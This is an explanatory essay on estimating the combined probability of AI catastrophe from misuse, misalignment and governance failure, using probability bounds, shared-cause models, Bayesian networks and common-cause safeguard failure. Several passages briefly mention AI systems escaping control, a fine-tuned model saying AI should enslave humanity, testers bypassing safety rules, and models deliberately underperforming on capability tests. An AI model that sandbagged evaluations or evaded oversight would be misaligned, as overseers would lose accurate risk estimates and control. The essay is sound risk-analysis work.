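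r = [P(A ∩ B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √{P(A)[1 − P(A)] × P(B)[1 − P(B)]}.

Ferson and colleagues warn that the correlation r between two events cannot take every value from −1 to +1. For marginal probabilities of 4% and 10%, r can reach +0.61 but cannot go below −0.07, and an analyst who entered −0.5 would get a negative joint probability. Higher marginals allow a more negative r. Two pathways at 40% each give a total of 64% if they are independent and 80% if they are mutually exclusive.

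A warning shot affects the total more through the marginals than through dependence. Suppose an estimator gives a lesser misuse disaster a 25% probability, and puts misalignment at 4% if it happens and 12% if it does not. Her marginal for misalignment is then 10%. If she stops believing that such a disaster would reduce the risk, that marginal rises to 12%, and the total for all three pathways under independence rises from 18.8% to 20.6%. This adds 1.8 points, whereas the most extreme negative dependence could add only 1.2 points with the original marginals.

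The same is true of central control. Suppose a single project would mean a 1% risk from misuse and a 10% risk from a seizure of power, several projects would mean 7% and 2%, and each arrangement is equally likely. The marginal risks are then 4% and 6%. If the two risks are independent within each arrangement, their negative dependence overall makes the total only 0.12 points higher than it would be under full independence. But the total is 10.9% with a single project and 8.9% with several, a difference that matters to anyone choosing between them.

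### Marginals that are themselves ranges

Most people who put misalignment at 10% would accept that it could be 7% or 15%. Probability bounds analysis replaces each marginal probability with a range, then finds the lowest and highest totals possible given those ranges and any dependence the analyst cannot rule out.

If each pathway's probability can range from half to double its figure in the running example, the ranges are 2% to 8% for misuse, 5% to 20% for misalignment and 3% to 12% for governance failure. With no assumption about dependence, the total is at least 5%, the largest of the lower ends, and at most 40%, the sum of the upper ends.

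| Assumption about dependence | Total | All three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% to 40% | 0 to 8% |
| Positive | 5% to 35.2% | 0.003% to 8% |
| Independent | 9.7% to 35.2% | 0.003% to 0.19% |
| Negative | 9.7% to 40% | 0 to 0.19% |

("Positive" here means that the chance of escaping all three pathways and the chance of suffering all three are both at least as high as under independence. "Negative" means that both are at most as high.)

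Most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the marginal probabilities. If the pathways are assumed independent, the total's range is already 25 percentage points wide, and dropping that assumption adds about five points at each end. Dependence matters far more for the probability that all three pathways occur, where dropping the assumption raises the upper end from 0.19% to 8%.

For two independent pathways, P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) equals 1 − [1 − P(A)] × [1 − P(B)], but the two expressions can give different results when the marginals are ranges. The first uses each marginal twice, so a careless calculation can combine a low value of P(A) in one place with a high value in the other. For misuse and misalignment, this mistake gives 5.4% to 27.9%, while the second expression gives the correct 6.9% to 26.4%.

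Probability bounds analysis also works with whole distributions, which an analyst needs when the size of a loss matters as well as whether it occurs. If a quantity's distribution is not known exactly, the analyst gives it a probability box, a pair of curves that bound its cumulative distribution. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) develops a version that allows for unknown dependence, including between quantities with boxes and those with precise distributions. Its example is deciding how many animals to test before admitting an imported herd. The infection rate and the cost of an outbreak have boxes, while the two measures of the test's accuracy have precise distributions. If all inputs are independent, the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million lies between 0 and 47.7%. The upper limit rises to 52.5% when Iskandar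 makes no assumption about how the infection rate and outbreak cost relate to the test's accuracy. Iskandar calls such effects material, but here too most of the width comes from the imprecise marginals.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A range of 5% to 40% is little help to someone who has to act, but there is a good reason not to invent a narrower one. Ferson and colleagues quote a reply by Williamson, who had worked on such bounds in the 1980s, that loose bounds show the danger of assuming independence merely to get a single answer.

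How much the width of the range matters depends on the decision. If a government would slow AI development at any total above 4%, a range of 5% to 40% is enough to decide. If the threshold were 15%, neither that range nor the narrower range of 10% to 20% from the original marginals would be enough.

Choosing between options is harder, and Iskandar describes several rules for it. A programme might cut the risk from misalignment from 10% to 5% and leave the other two marginals unchanged. The total would lie between 10% and 20% without the programme and between 6% and 15% with it. Interval dominance, which prefers an option only if its worst case beats the other's best case, cannot rank the two options because the ranges overlap. A more cautious rule compares worst cases, and the programme lowers the worst case by five points.

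Maximality instead compares the options under each admissible set of probabilities. If the programme prevents some misalignment catastrophes and causes no others, it cannot raise the total, however the pathways are related. It could lower the total by as much as five points, or by nothing if every catastrophe it prevents would have coincided with one from another pathway. The bounds are therefore enough to justify the programme if it is free, but not if its cost is equivalent to two points of risk.

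The bounds are least useful for planning against several catastrophes at once. If someone is deciding whether to stock food for a world hit by two of them, the original marginals imply only that the probability of such a world is between 0 and 10%.

Knowing a little about how the right failures are related can narrow the bounds a great deal. Ferson and colleagues estimate the risk that a pressure tank ruptures while a pump is filling it. Assuming that all the parts fail independently gives 3.5 ruptures per 100,000 uses, while assuming nothing about dependence gives a range of 3 to 14. Making specific assumptions about some relationships and none about others narrows the range to between 3.499 and 3.504. If they drop only the assumption about how failures of the pressure switch relate to failures of the parts that should shut the pump down, the range widens to between 3.5 and 13.5. That relationship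 matters so much because a rupture by that route requires the switch and at least one of those other parts to fail together.

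## Modelling the causes that pathways share

Without an assumption about dependence, the total in the running example could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. To choose a figure in that range, an estimator needs a reason to think the pathways would, or would not, lead to catastrophe in the same futures. Most of the reasons people give are shared causes, which are conditions, such as weak regulation, that change the probability of several pathways at once. To model a shared cause, the estimator lists the states it could be in, estimates the probability of every pathway in each state, and averages over the states.

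The main candidates for shared causes of AI catastrophe are capability growth, competition between developers, the quality of regulation, the release of model weights, and reliance on a few models. Each belongs in the probability model only if it affects the probability of at least two pathways. The evidence for such an effect is strongest for capability growth and the release of model weights, though even for these two, part of the link is supported only by argument.

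### Capability growth

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards this skill as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. A developer that builds a better programming assistant therefore also builds a better tool for criminals.

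These improvements have come quickly. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task models can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded the projections. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts at AISI. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a later test on real software and hardware, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

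Such tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack, so on their own they are evidence about misuse. But the same skill would help a misaligned system escape control. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. These results do not show that a more skilled model is also more likely to attack without permission, so the link to misalignment has been argued but not demonstrated.

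Capability growth may also weaken oversight, which guards against both pathways because monitoring can catch a criminal using a model as well as a model pursuing its own ends. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) examines how AI systems could become harder to audit before release, monitor in use and investigate after an incident. It draws on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis, so the link between capability growth and weaker oversight rests largely on judgement. As AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains, oversight matters more as systems take on longer tasks with less supervision.

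Some evidence also suggests that capability growth does not simply multiply risk. The UK government, announcing AISI's first trends report, said that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still bypass every system they tested, but the newer models were harder to misuse in this respect. The effect of capability growth on misuse therefore depends partly on whether safeguards improve as fast.

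### The other candidates

There is some evidence on how releasing model weights could contribute to misuse. AISI found that models with public weights now trail the best closed models on cyber tests by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, though it warns that they may not match the most recent jumps in capability. Once weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor the model's use or withdraw it, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain it.

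Retraining may connect misuse to misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The retrained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect also appeared in a model with public weights. It disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. Someone who retrains a public model for one narrow harmful purpose might therefore produce a much more broadly misaligned system. The experiment supports the step from harmful training data to misaligned answers, but only argument supports the further step to a catastrophe.

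The claim that competition affects both pathways also rests only on argument. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the frameworks in which AI companies say which capabilities call for extra precautions. Most of these frameworks judge a new model by what it adds to the models already available. Jackson and colleagues warn that this could gradually normalise intolerable risks, since each release of a dangerous model makes the next one look less exceptional. They considered only cyberattacks, but a company that judged the risk of losing control in the same way would also relax its precautions against that risk.

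Regulation may be a shared cause because one set of rules often covers several pathways. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that this code and California's SB 53 require or recommend risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. If regulators accept poor assessments, they will probably do so for both misuse and misalignment. This evidence does not measure how much improving regulation would lower either risk.

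Reliance on a few models is a shared cause because a flaw in a widely used model is present everywhere the model is used, and a criminal could exploit it or the system could fail by itself. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give the example of hospitals that adopt similar diagnostic models and so disadvantage the same patients. Insurers also worry about shared models. The mechanism is plausible, but the example is hypothetical and far less severe than a catastrophe.

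### A model with one shared cause

No study yet provides the probabilities needed to model these causes, so the figures here are invented. Suppose AI governance over the period has a 25% probability of being weak and a 75% probability of being strong. Governance here is a background condition, and a governance catastrophe is a separate event that weak governance makes more likely.

| | Weak governance (25%) | Strong governance (75%) | Overall |
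|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse catastrophe | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Misalignment catastrophe | 28% | 4% | 10% |
| Governance catastrophe | 18% | 2% | 6% |
| At least one | 46.9% | 7.8% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.504% | 0.0016% | 0.127% |

The overall figures for the three pathways are the marginal probabilities from the running example. For misalignment, the weighted average is 0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 4% = 10%.

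The rows for "at least one" and "all three" require conditional independence, the assumption that the pathways are unrelated once the state of governance is known. The total is then

- 1 − 0.90 × 0.72 × 0.82 = 46.9% if governance is weak,
- 1 − 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.98 = 7.8% if governance is strong, and
- 0.25 × 46.9% + 0.75 × 7.8% = 17.6% overall.

The shared cause lowers the probability of at least one catastrophe by 1.2 points from the 18.8% calculated under full independence, as positive dependence normally does. It raises the probability of two or more catastrophes from 1.2% to 2.3%, and the probability of all three from 0.024% to 0.127%, about a fivefold increase.

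In this model, catastrophes are correlated only because each is evidence about governance, and none can cause another. Weak governance accounts for 2.5 of the 4 percentage points of misuse risk, so learning that misuse has led to catastrophe raises the probability of weak governance from 25% to 62.5%. The probability of a misalignment catastrophe then rises from 10% to 0.625 × 28% + 0.375 × 4% = 19%.

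How strongly a shared cause links two pathways depends on how much it moves each of them. Let w be the probability of the weak state, a₁ and a₀ the probability of misuse in the weak and strong states, and b₁ and b₀ the same for misalignment. Then

P(A ∩ B) − P(A) × P(B) = w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀).

Here this comes to 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.08 × 0.24 = 0.0036, which raises the joint probability from 0.40% to 0.76%. If the state made no difference to one of the pathways, one bracket would be zero and the dependence would disappear. If the state raised one risk and lowered the other, as a single central AI project might, the dependence would be negative. Correlations between rare events are often small even when one event makes the other much more likely. In this model, the correlation between misuse and misalignment is only 0.06, although one catastrophe nearly doubles the probability of the other.

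Conditional independence is a strong assumption because it requires that no other cause links the pathways. For example, misuse and misalignment would still tend to occur in the same weakly governed futures if capabilities grew quickly in some of those futures and slowly in others. A direct influence of one pathway on another would also violate the assumption, for instance if a misuse disaster led governments to put untested AI systems in charge of the response. An estimator who suspects either has to add it to the model.

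The model can also estimate the benefit of better governance. Two thirds of the total risk comes from the quarter of futures in which governance is weak. Reducing the probability of weak governance from 25% to 15% would lower the total to 13.7%. Halving the misalignment risk in both states would have about the same effect, lowering the total to 13.5%. The governance estimate holds only if weak governance causes the danger. If an arms race caused both the danger and the weak governance, a new law that did nothing about the race might lower the risk much less.

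### Estimating only for the likeliest world

The most common error with a shared cause happens before anyone combines the estimates, when experts consider only the most likely world. An expert asked about the risk from misuse may picture that world, which here has strong governance, and answer 2%. If the experts on misalignment and governance do the same, they answer 4% and 2%, and the combined total is 7.8%, less than half of the correct 17.6%.

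Each answer is right for a world with strong governance, but none of them is a marginal probability. A better model of dependence cannot fix this, because if 2%, 4% and 2% are used as the marginals, the total cannot exceed 8% however the pathways are related. Almost all of the missing risk is in the world with weak governance, which nobody considered.

Experts may also make different assumptions about the state of the world. If the misuse expert assumes weak governance and the other two assume strong governance, the figures are 10%, 4% and 2%, and treating them as independent gives 15.3%. This is close to the right answer only by coincidence, because the assumptions cannot both be true, and with other figures the same mixture could be far off. Agreeing on the possible states first and asking every expert about each one avoids this problem.

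### From one cause to a network

A Bayesian network does the same calculation with many causes. Its nodes stand for uncertain quantities, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first quantity directly influences the second. The nodes with arrows leading into a node are called its parents. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents has one set of probabilities. Software can use these tables to calculate the probability of any event in the network and recalculate it when evidence arrives.

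The two-state model is a network of four nodes. Governance has no parents, and arrows lead from it to the three pathways, each of which has a table of two probabilities. An estimator can give governance a parent, such as a node for an intense race between developers. Suppose the probability of a race is 50%, and governance is weak in 40% of futures with a race and 10% of those without. Weak governance still has a probability of 25%, so the total is still 17.6%. But an estimator who learns that a race is under way can now update the total to 0.4 × 46.9% + 0.6 × 7.8% = 23.4%. If there is no race, the total is 11.7%.

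We can also use the network to infer causes from effects. Learning that a misuse catastrophe has occurred raises the probability of weak governance to 62.5%, as before, which raises the probability of an intense race from 50% to 65%. Jackson and colleagues want to use networks this way to find which developments would bring the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks closest to an intolerable level.

Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. In this network, the race affects misalignment only through governance. If developers in a race also cut their own safety testing, which regulators may not see, the network needs a second arrow into misalignment, directly from the race. The table for misalignment then grows from two probabilities to four, one for each combination of race and governance.

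Tables like these grow exponentially, because a yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities. If all five candidate causes influenced all three pathways, each pathway would need 32 probabilities, or 96 in total, not counting the probabilities of the causes themselves. If each cause had three levels, the total would be 729. Experts could not give considered answers to that many questions, especially about combinations that nobody has observed.

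One way to shrink the tables is a noisy-OR gate. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own separate chance of producing the effect:

P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …,

where the product includes only the causes that are present. The term p₀, called the leak, is the probability that something outside the model produces the effect. In the two-state model, the 28% for misalignment under weak governance fits a leak of 4% and a 25% chance that weak governance leads to a catastrophe, since 1 − 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.28. Five causes then need six probabilities per pathway, not 32. The drawback is that a noisy-OR gate cannot represent causes that are harmless separately and dangerous together, such as powerful models with public weights and a lack of controls on the materials for making pathogens.

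Feedback is harder to represent because the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists among the limitations of the network approach. Weak governance might allow a disaster that frightens governments into strengthening governance, but a network with an arrow from governance to disaster cannot also have one from disaster to governance. Modellers can instead give each period its own nodes, so that governance in 2028 affects disasters in 2029, which affect governance in 2030. But every such link needs its own probabilities, and there is little evidence about how governments would respond to an AI disaster.

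### How current AI risk models treat dependence

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, have one of the most developed methods. They choose a scenario, such as a criminal group using AI to extort companies, and break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the steps that must succeed, and the resulting damage. They estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times, to get a distribution for the scenario's total risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cyberattacks. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, and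 AI models simulating experts helped extend the work to other scenarios.

This method deals with dependence in several ways. The experts estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying the probabilities does not assume that the steps are independent. They also give separate estimates for about five levels of AI capability, which treats capability much as the two-state model treats governance. If an attacker's skill affects several steps, the modeller can make it a common parent of those steps.

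Murray and colleagues also account for the fact that an expert who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others. They do this by taking all the values in each simulation run from one expert. Suppose one expert gives two successive steps a 60% chance each and another gives them 20% each. Using one expert at a time gives a 36% or 4% chance that both steps happen, an average of 20%. Averaging the experts' estimates for each step first would give 40% × 40% = 16%.

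Elsewhere in the method, Murray and colleagues assume that alternative paths to a successful attack are independent, except that they calculate any shared steps only once. They also do not model the relation between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though they expect easier attacks to attract more people. Suppose AI is equally likely to lead to 100 attempts with a 10% chance of success each or 300 attempts with a 30% chance each. The expected number of successes is the average of 10 and 90, which is 50. Multiplying the average number of attempts (200) by the average chance of success (20%) gives only 40.

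They set the leak in their gates to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that the gates do not cover every route to success. Doing the same in the two-state model would remove the 4% misalignment risk that remains under strong governance, and lower the marginal probability of misalignment from 10% to 6.25%.

The most interesting cause that Murray and colleagues' estimates share is their dependence on tests of what AI models can do. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, the risk estimate for every scenario will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of this would outweigh every other quantity if they included it. Such an error would be more serious for an overall figure than a mistake about any one pathway, because adding more scenarios would not average it out.

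The method does not produce a total for all AI risk. Murray and colleagues would like one, but found that scenarios had to be very detailed before experts could estimate them credibly, so they gave up breadth. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks and do not combine misuse with misalignment.

Jackson and colleagues start from the network instead of from separate attack scenarios. Its nodes include the capabilities of AI models, the behaviour of attackers and the strength of defences. They use phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or other information) to show how one could be built. Where data are scarce, they would treat an expert's opinion as a small imaginary dataset, whose size reflects the expert's confidence. An estimate of 20% with a weight of ten counts as two successes in ten trials. If ten real trials then produce five successes, the updated estimate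 is seven in twenty, or 35%.

A network makes shared causes easy to include, but Jackson and colleagues leave open whether to build one large network or a separate one for each kind of threshold. They expect researchers to start with small and medium-sized networks on narrow questions. The choice between one network and several matters a great deal for a total across pathways, because separate networks can contain the same cause. If two networks both include a node for weak regulation, each will produce sound marginals, but combining their results as if they were independent ignores the dependence that weak regulation creates between them.

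Wisakanto and colleagues avoid calculating a total probability. Assessors place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card shows the highest level in each part of the assessment and the highest overall. They argue that reducing everything to one measure would hide how the risks differ and interact. They ask assessors to look for dangerous combinations of an AI system's features, and suggest Bayesian networks for closely related pathways.

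Taking the maximum keeps the worst scenario visible, which averaging would not, but it doesn't show how many serious scenarios there are. Fifty independent scenarios with a 1% probability each have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one catastrophe, while the maximum is still 1%. As a measure of probability alone, the maximum is only a lower bound on the total. The bands are also too wide to show much of the effect of dependence. The top likelihood band runs from 10% to 50%, which includes both 17.6% and 18.8%.

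In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) models dependence directly, but for a far smaller problem. His example is a delivery business that uses AI to forecast demand, pick goods in a warehouse and deliver them. He proposes Markov chains to give the probability of moving from one state to another, such as from normal operation to partial failure, and copulas to join the separate distributions of costs and delays into a joint one. Where AI data are missing, he borrows distributions from similar processes, such as older warehouse machinery. No similar process exists for an AI takeover, so this borrowing does not carry over easily to the catastrophes considered here.

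### Whether modelling dependence is worth the trouble

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* concludes that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Suppose an attack needs both steps, and each has a 90% chance of success with a capable model and a 10% chance with a weak one. If the two kinds of model are equally likely, each step has a 50% chance overall, and assuming independence gives the attack a 25% chance. The correct figure is 41%, the average of 81% with a capable model and 1% with a weak one. Assuming independence therefore tends to understate the risk within a pathway, where several steps must all succeed, although it usually overstates the combined risk across pathways.

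The same paper gives a serious argument for leaving dependence out. Each pair of parameters needs its own estimate of how the two are related, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parameters (five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45). If those estimates are guesses, they may add more uncertainty than they remove. Many workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were justified when data are so poor, because such models can give a false impression of accuracy.

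This argument is stronger against estimating every pair separately than against modelling a shared cause. Modelling ten pathways with one two-state cause requires 21 probabilities, two for each pathway and one for the cause. Estimating every pair requires 55 numbers, ten marginals and 45 pairwise correlations, and these still do not determine how likely three or more catastrophes are to happen together. The 21 probabilities are enough only if one cause explains most of the dependence, which is itself a guess.

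The running example shows where the extra guesses do harm. All four versions below have the same marginals of 4%, 10% and 6%.

| Assumption | Total | At least two catastrophes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pathways | 18.8% | 1.2% | 0.024% |
| Weak governance in 25% of futures, as above | 17.6% | 2.3% | 0.127% |
| Very weak governance in 10% of futures | 16.4% | 3.2% | 0.40% |
| All risk confined to the worst 10% of futures | 10.0% | 7.6% | 2.4% |

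(In the third version the risks from misuse, misalignment and governance failure are 22%, 55% and 33% if governance is very weak, and 2%, 5% and 3% otherwise. In the last they are 40%, 100% and 60% in the worst futures and zero in the rest.)

The last version is extreme, since it makes a misalignment catastrophe certain in some futures and impossible in the others. An estimator could reasonably be unsure whether to use the second or third version, but the choice changes the total by little more than a percentage point, much less than most people's uncertainty about the marginals. If the marginals are sound and only the total matters, assuming independence is an acceptable simplification here. Thinking about shared causes is still worthwhile, mainly because it stops experts from estimating only for the most likely world, a mistake that produced a ten-point error.

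The same uncertainty changes the joint probability of all three catastrophes by a factor of three. A planner who went back to assuming independence because of this uncertainty would be using 0.024%, the lowest figure in the table, without any evidence for it.

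## Safeguards that fail together

Most pathways have safeguards. Before a criminal can use an AI model to build a weapon, the model has to comply with the request, the developer's monitoring has to miss the conversation, and the staff who review suspicious accounts have to overlook the criminal's account. Any one of these safeguards can stop the attempt, so a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Engineers say that such safeguards are in series.

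Suppose each of three safeguards fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If they always coincide, all three fail together 10% of the time. Independence is therefore the optimistic assumption here, and wrongly assuming it could understate a pathway's marginal probability by a factor of up to 100.

Safeguards can also fail together less often than they would if they were independent. If a developer trains its monitor on requests that the model wrongly accepts, the monitor and the model become less likely to fail together. But that takes deliberate work, and safeguards that the same people build in the same way will tend to share weaknesses.

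### The four layers of *AI Survival Stories*

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply this reasoning to the whole risk from AI. They use the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each layer of protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Humanity survives if any of four layers holds:

- technical plateau, where scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful,
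- cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research that would make it so,
- alignment, where powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, and
- oversight, where people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy it.

Doom in their sense covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, over a few thousand years. To estimate it, they multiply the probability that each layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate the method with several imaginary estimators, who give each layer these chances of success if the earlier ones fail:

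| Estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity can get below 5% only by giving alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75% if both plateaus fail.

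Like Growiec and Prettner's formula, theirs does not require independence, but an estimator can still assume it through the choice of inputs. Suppose an estimator thinks each layer, judged separately, has an even chance of holding, but that the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless. Each layer fails 30% of the time in a careful world and 70% of the time in a reckless one. All four then fail in 0.8% of careful worlds and 24.0% of reckless ones, so doom has a probability of 12.4%, twice the moderate optimist's figure. Entering 50% for every layer ignores the fact that each failure makes it more likely that the world is reckless. The correct inputs are the probabilities that each layer fails given that the earlier layers failed, which are 50%, 58%, 64% and 67%.

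The challenges facing different layers can have a shared cause. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each layer faces its own challenge, structurally independent of the others. For example, a ban has to overcome a race between developers, while oversight has to be almost perfectly reliable for a very long time. But the same race would also leave developers less time for alignment and oversight.

### Replies to the model

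*What are the odds?*, a commentary by Grossi (2025), describes a more direct link between the layers. People will probably use AI to help oversee powerful AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi splits oversight's 50% chance of success equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that do not. If alignment fails, only the second group can work, so oversight's chance of success falls to 25% and the probability of doom rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) Adding a third group of methods, which work only if a ban does, raises the probability of doom to 10.4%.

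These figures depend on how Grossi groups the methods, because he lacks information and so gives each group an equal share, a rule he admits is controversial. His premises may also imply a higher figure. He assumes that oversight would be certain to succeed if AI were aligned. If alignment has an even chance, AI-based oversight then works in half of futures. If oversight's overall chance of working is 50%, those futures account for all of it, so oversight would never work after alignment had failed, and doom would be 12.5%. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that their 50% for oversight already assumes that alignment has failed. That defends the formula, but an estimator who treats oversight as a separate problem will still enter too high a chance of success for it.

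Grossi also points out that attempting one safeguard can weaken another. A frightening accident might lead governments to cut funding for AI research without fully stopping development. If a powerful system emerged anyway, people would have only outdated methods for controlling it.

In a published reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) questions the model's assumption that reaching one layer ends the danger. AI might gradually make many connected institutions more fragile until some shock brings them down together, as in a financial crisis. Systems too weak to take over could still do this, so a technical plateau would not guarantee survival. If a plateau has a 50% chance and leaves a 10% risk of such a collapse, that risk adds five percentage points to the moderate optimist's 6.25%. She would also count a future of very low human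 wellbeing as an existential catastrophe.

In *Responses to Critics* (December 2025), Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition leaves out such low wellbeing, but reply that the model can handle gradual harm. If weak systems destroyed humanity over centuries, they argue, those systems would have been powerful enough that the technical plateau would count as having failed. This keeps the formula intact but makes a technical plateau harder to reach, so an estimator has to give the plateau a lower probability.

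In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) makes the opposite objection, that the method overlooks ways to survive and so gives only an upper bound on the probability of doom. For example, in a world with many powerful AI systems, aligned ones might restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story and agree that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high. If the fifth story had a 20% chance of coming true when the other four failed, the moderate optimist's figure would fall to 5%. But this story requires some systems to be aligned, and if every developer used the same flawed training method, the systems meant to restrain the others could be misaligned too.

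### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. They call it common cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. A reactor may have three pumps when it needs only one, but the same maintenance mistake on all three can make them fail together.

The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model. As ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains, the analyst attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to common causes and the rest to the component alone. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* adds the other main assumption, that a common cause makes every component in the group fail. If each of n safeguards fails with probability q, then approximately

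P(all fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ.

If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and β is 0.1, a common cause makes all three fail 1% of the time. Otherwise, each fails independently 9% of the time, so all three fail 0.09³ ≈ 0.07% of the time. The total is 1.07%, almost eleven times the 0.1% it would be if the safeguards were fully independent.

| Number of safeguards | Independent | β = 10% | β = 30% |
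|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 3.49% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 3.00% |

If safeguards fail independently, each additional one cuts the probability of total failure tenfold. With common causes, that probability can never fall below βq, here 1% or 3%, however many safeguards are added. When β, the common-cause fraction, is a tenth, adding a fourth safeguard lowers the probability by only 0.06 percentage points, while keeping three safeguards and halving β lowers it by almost half a point, to 0.59%.

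Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, measure reliability in nines, so that 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. Three safeguards of one nine each provide three nines together if they fail independently, but slightly less than two if a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared by all three (β = 0.1).

The beta-factor model is a special case of the shared-cause model with two states. In the bad state, which has a probability of 1%, every safeguard fails, and in the good state each fails independently 9% of the time. Real common causes are often weaker. A flaw might defeat two safeguards out of three, or raise the failure rate of all three from 10% to 40%. The model also suits identical parts, such as three pumps, better than safeguards of very different quality. If one safeguard fails only 0.5% of the time, the probability that all three fail cannot exceed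 0.5%, but a β taken from the weaker two could give a higher figure.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Browns Ferry

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of a serious accident at American nuclear power plants. Its analysts had few records of joint failures, so they used a shortcut to estimate how likely these were. They calculated a low probability from one model and a high probability from another, then took the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

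The probability that all three safeguards fail is 0.1% if they are independent and 10% if they are completely dependent, so the geometric mean is 1%. The lowest possible probability is zero, and using it instead of 0.1% would make the geometric mean zero too. The 1% is close to the beta-factor model's 1.07% only by coincidence. If each safeguard failed 1% of the time, the geometric mean would be 0.01%, while the beta-factor model, with β still at a tenth, would give 0.1%.

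The analysts justified the shortcut by assuming a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, with the two models placed symmetrically around its centre. The geometric mean of the two models' estimates is then the distribution's median. Someone who is unsure which model is right should use the distribution's mean, which is higher than the median. If 90% of the distribution for the three safeguards lies between 0.1% and 10%, the mean is about 2.7%.

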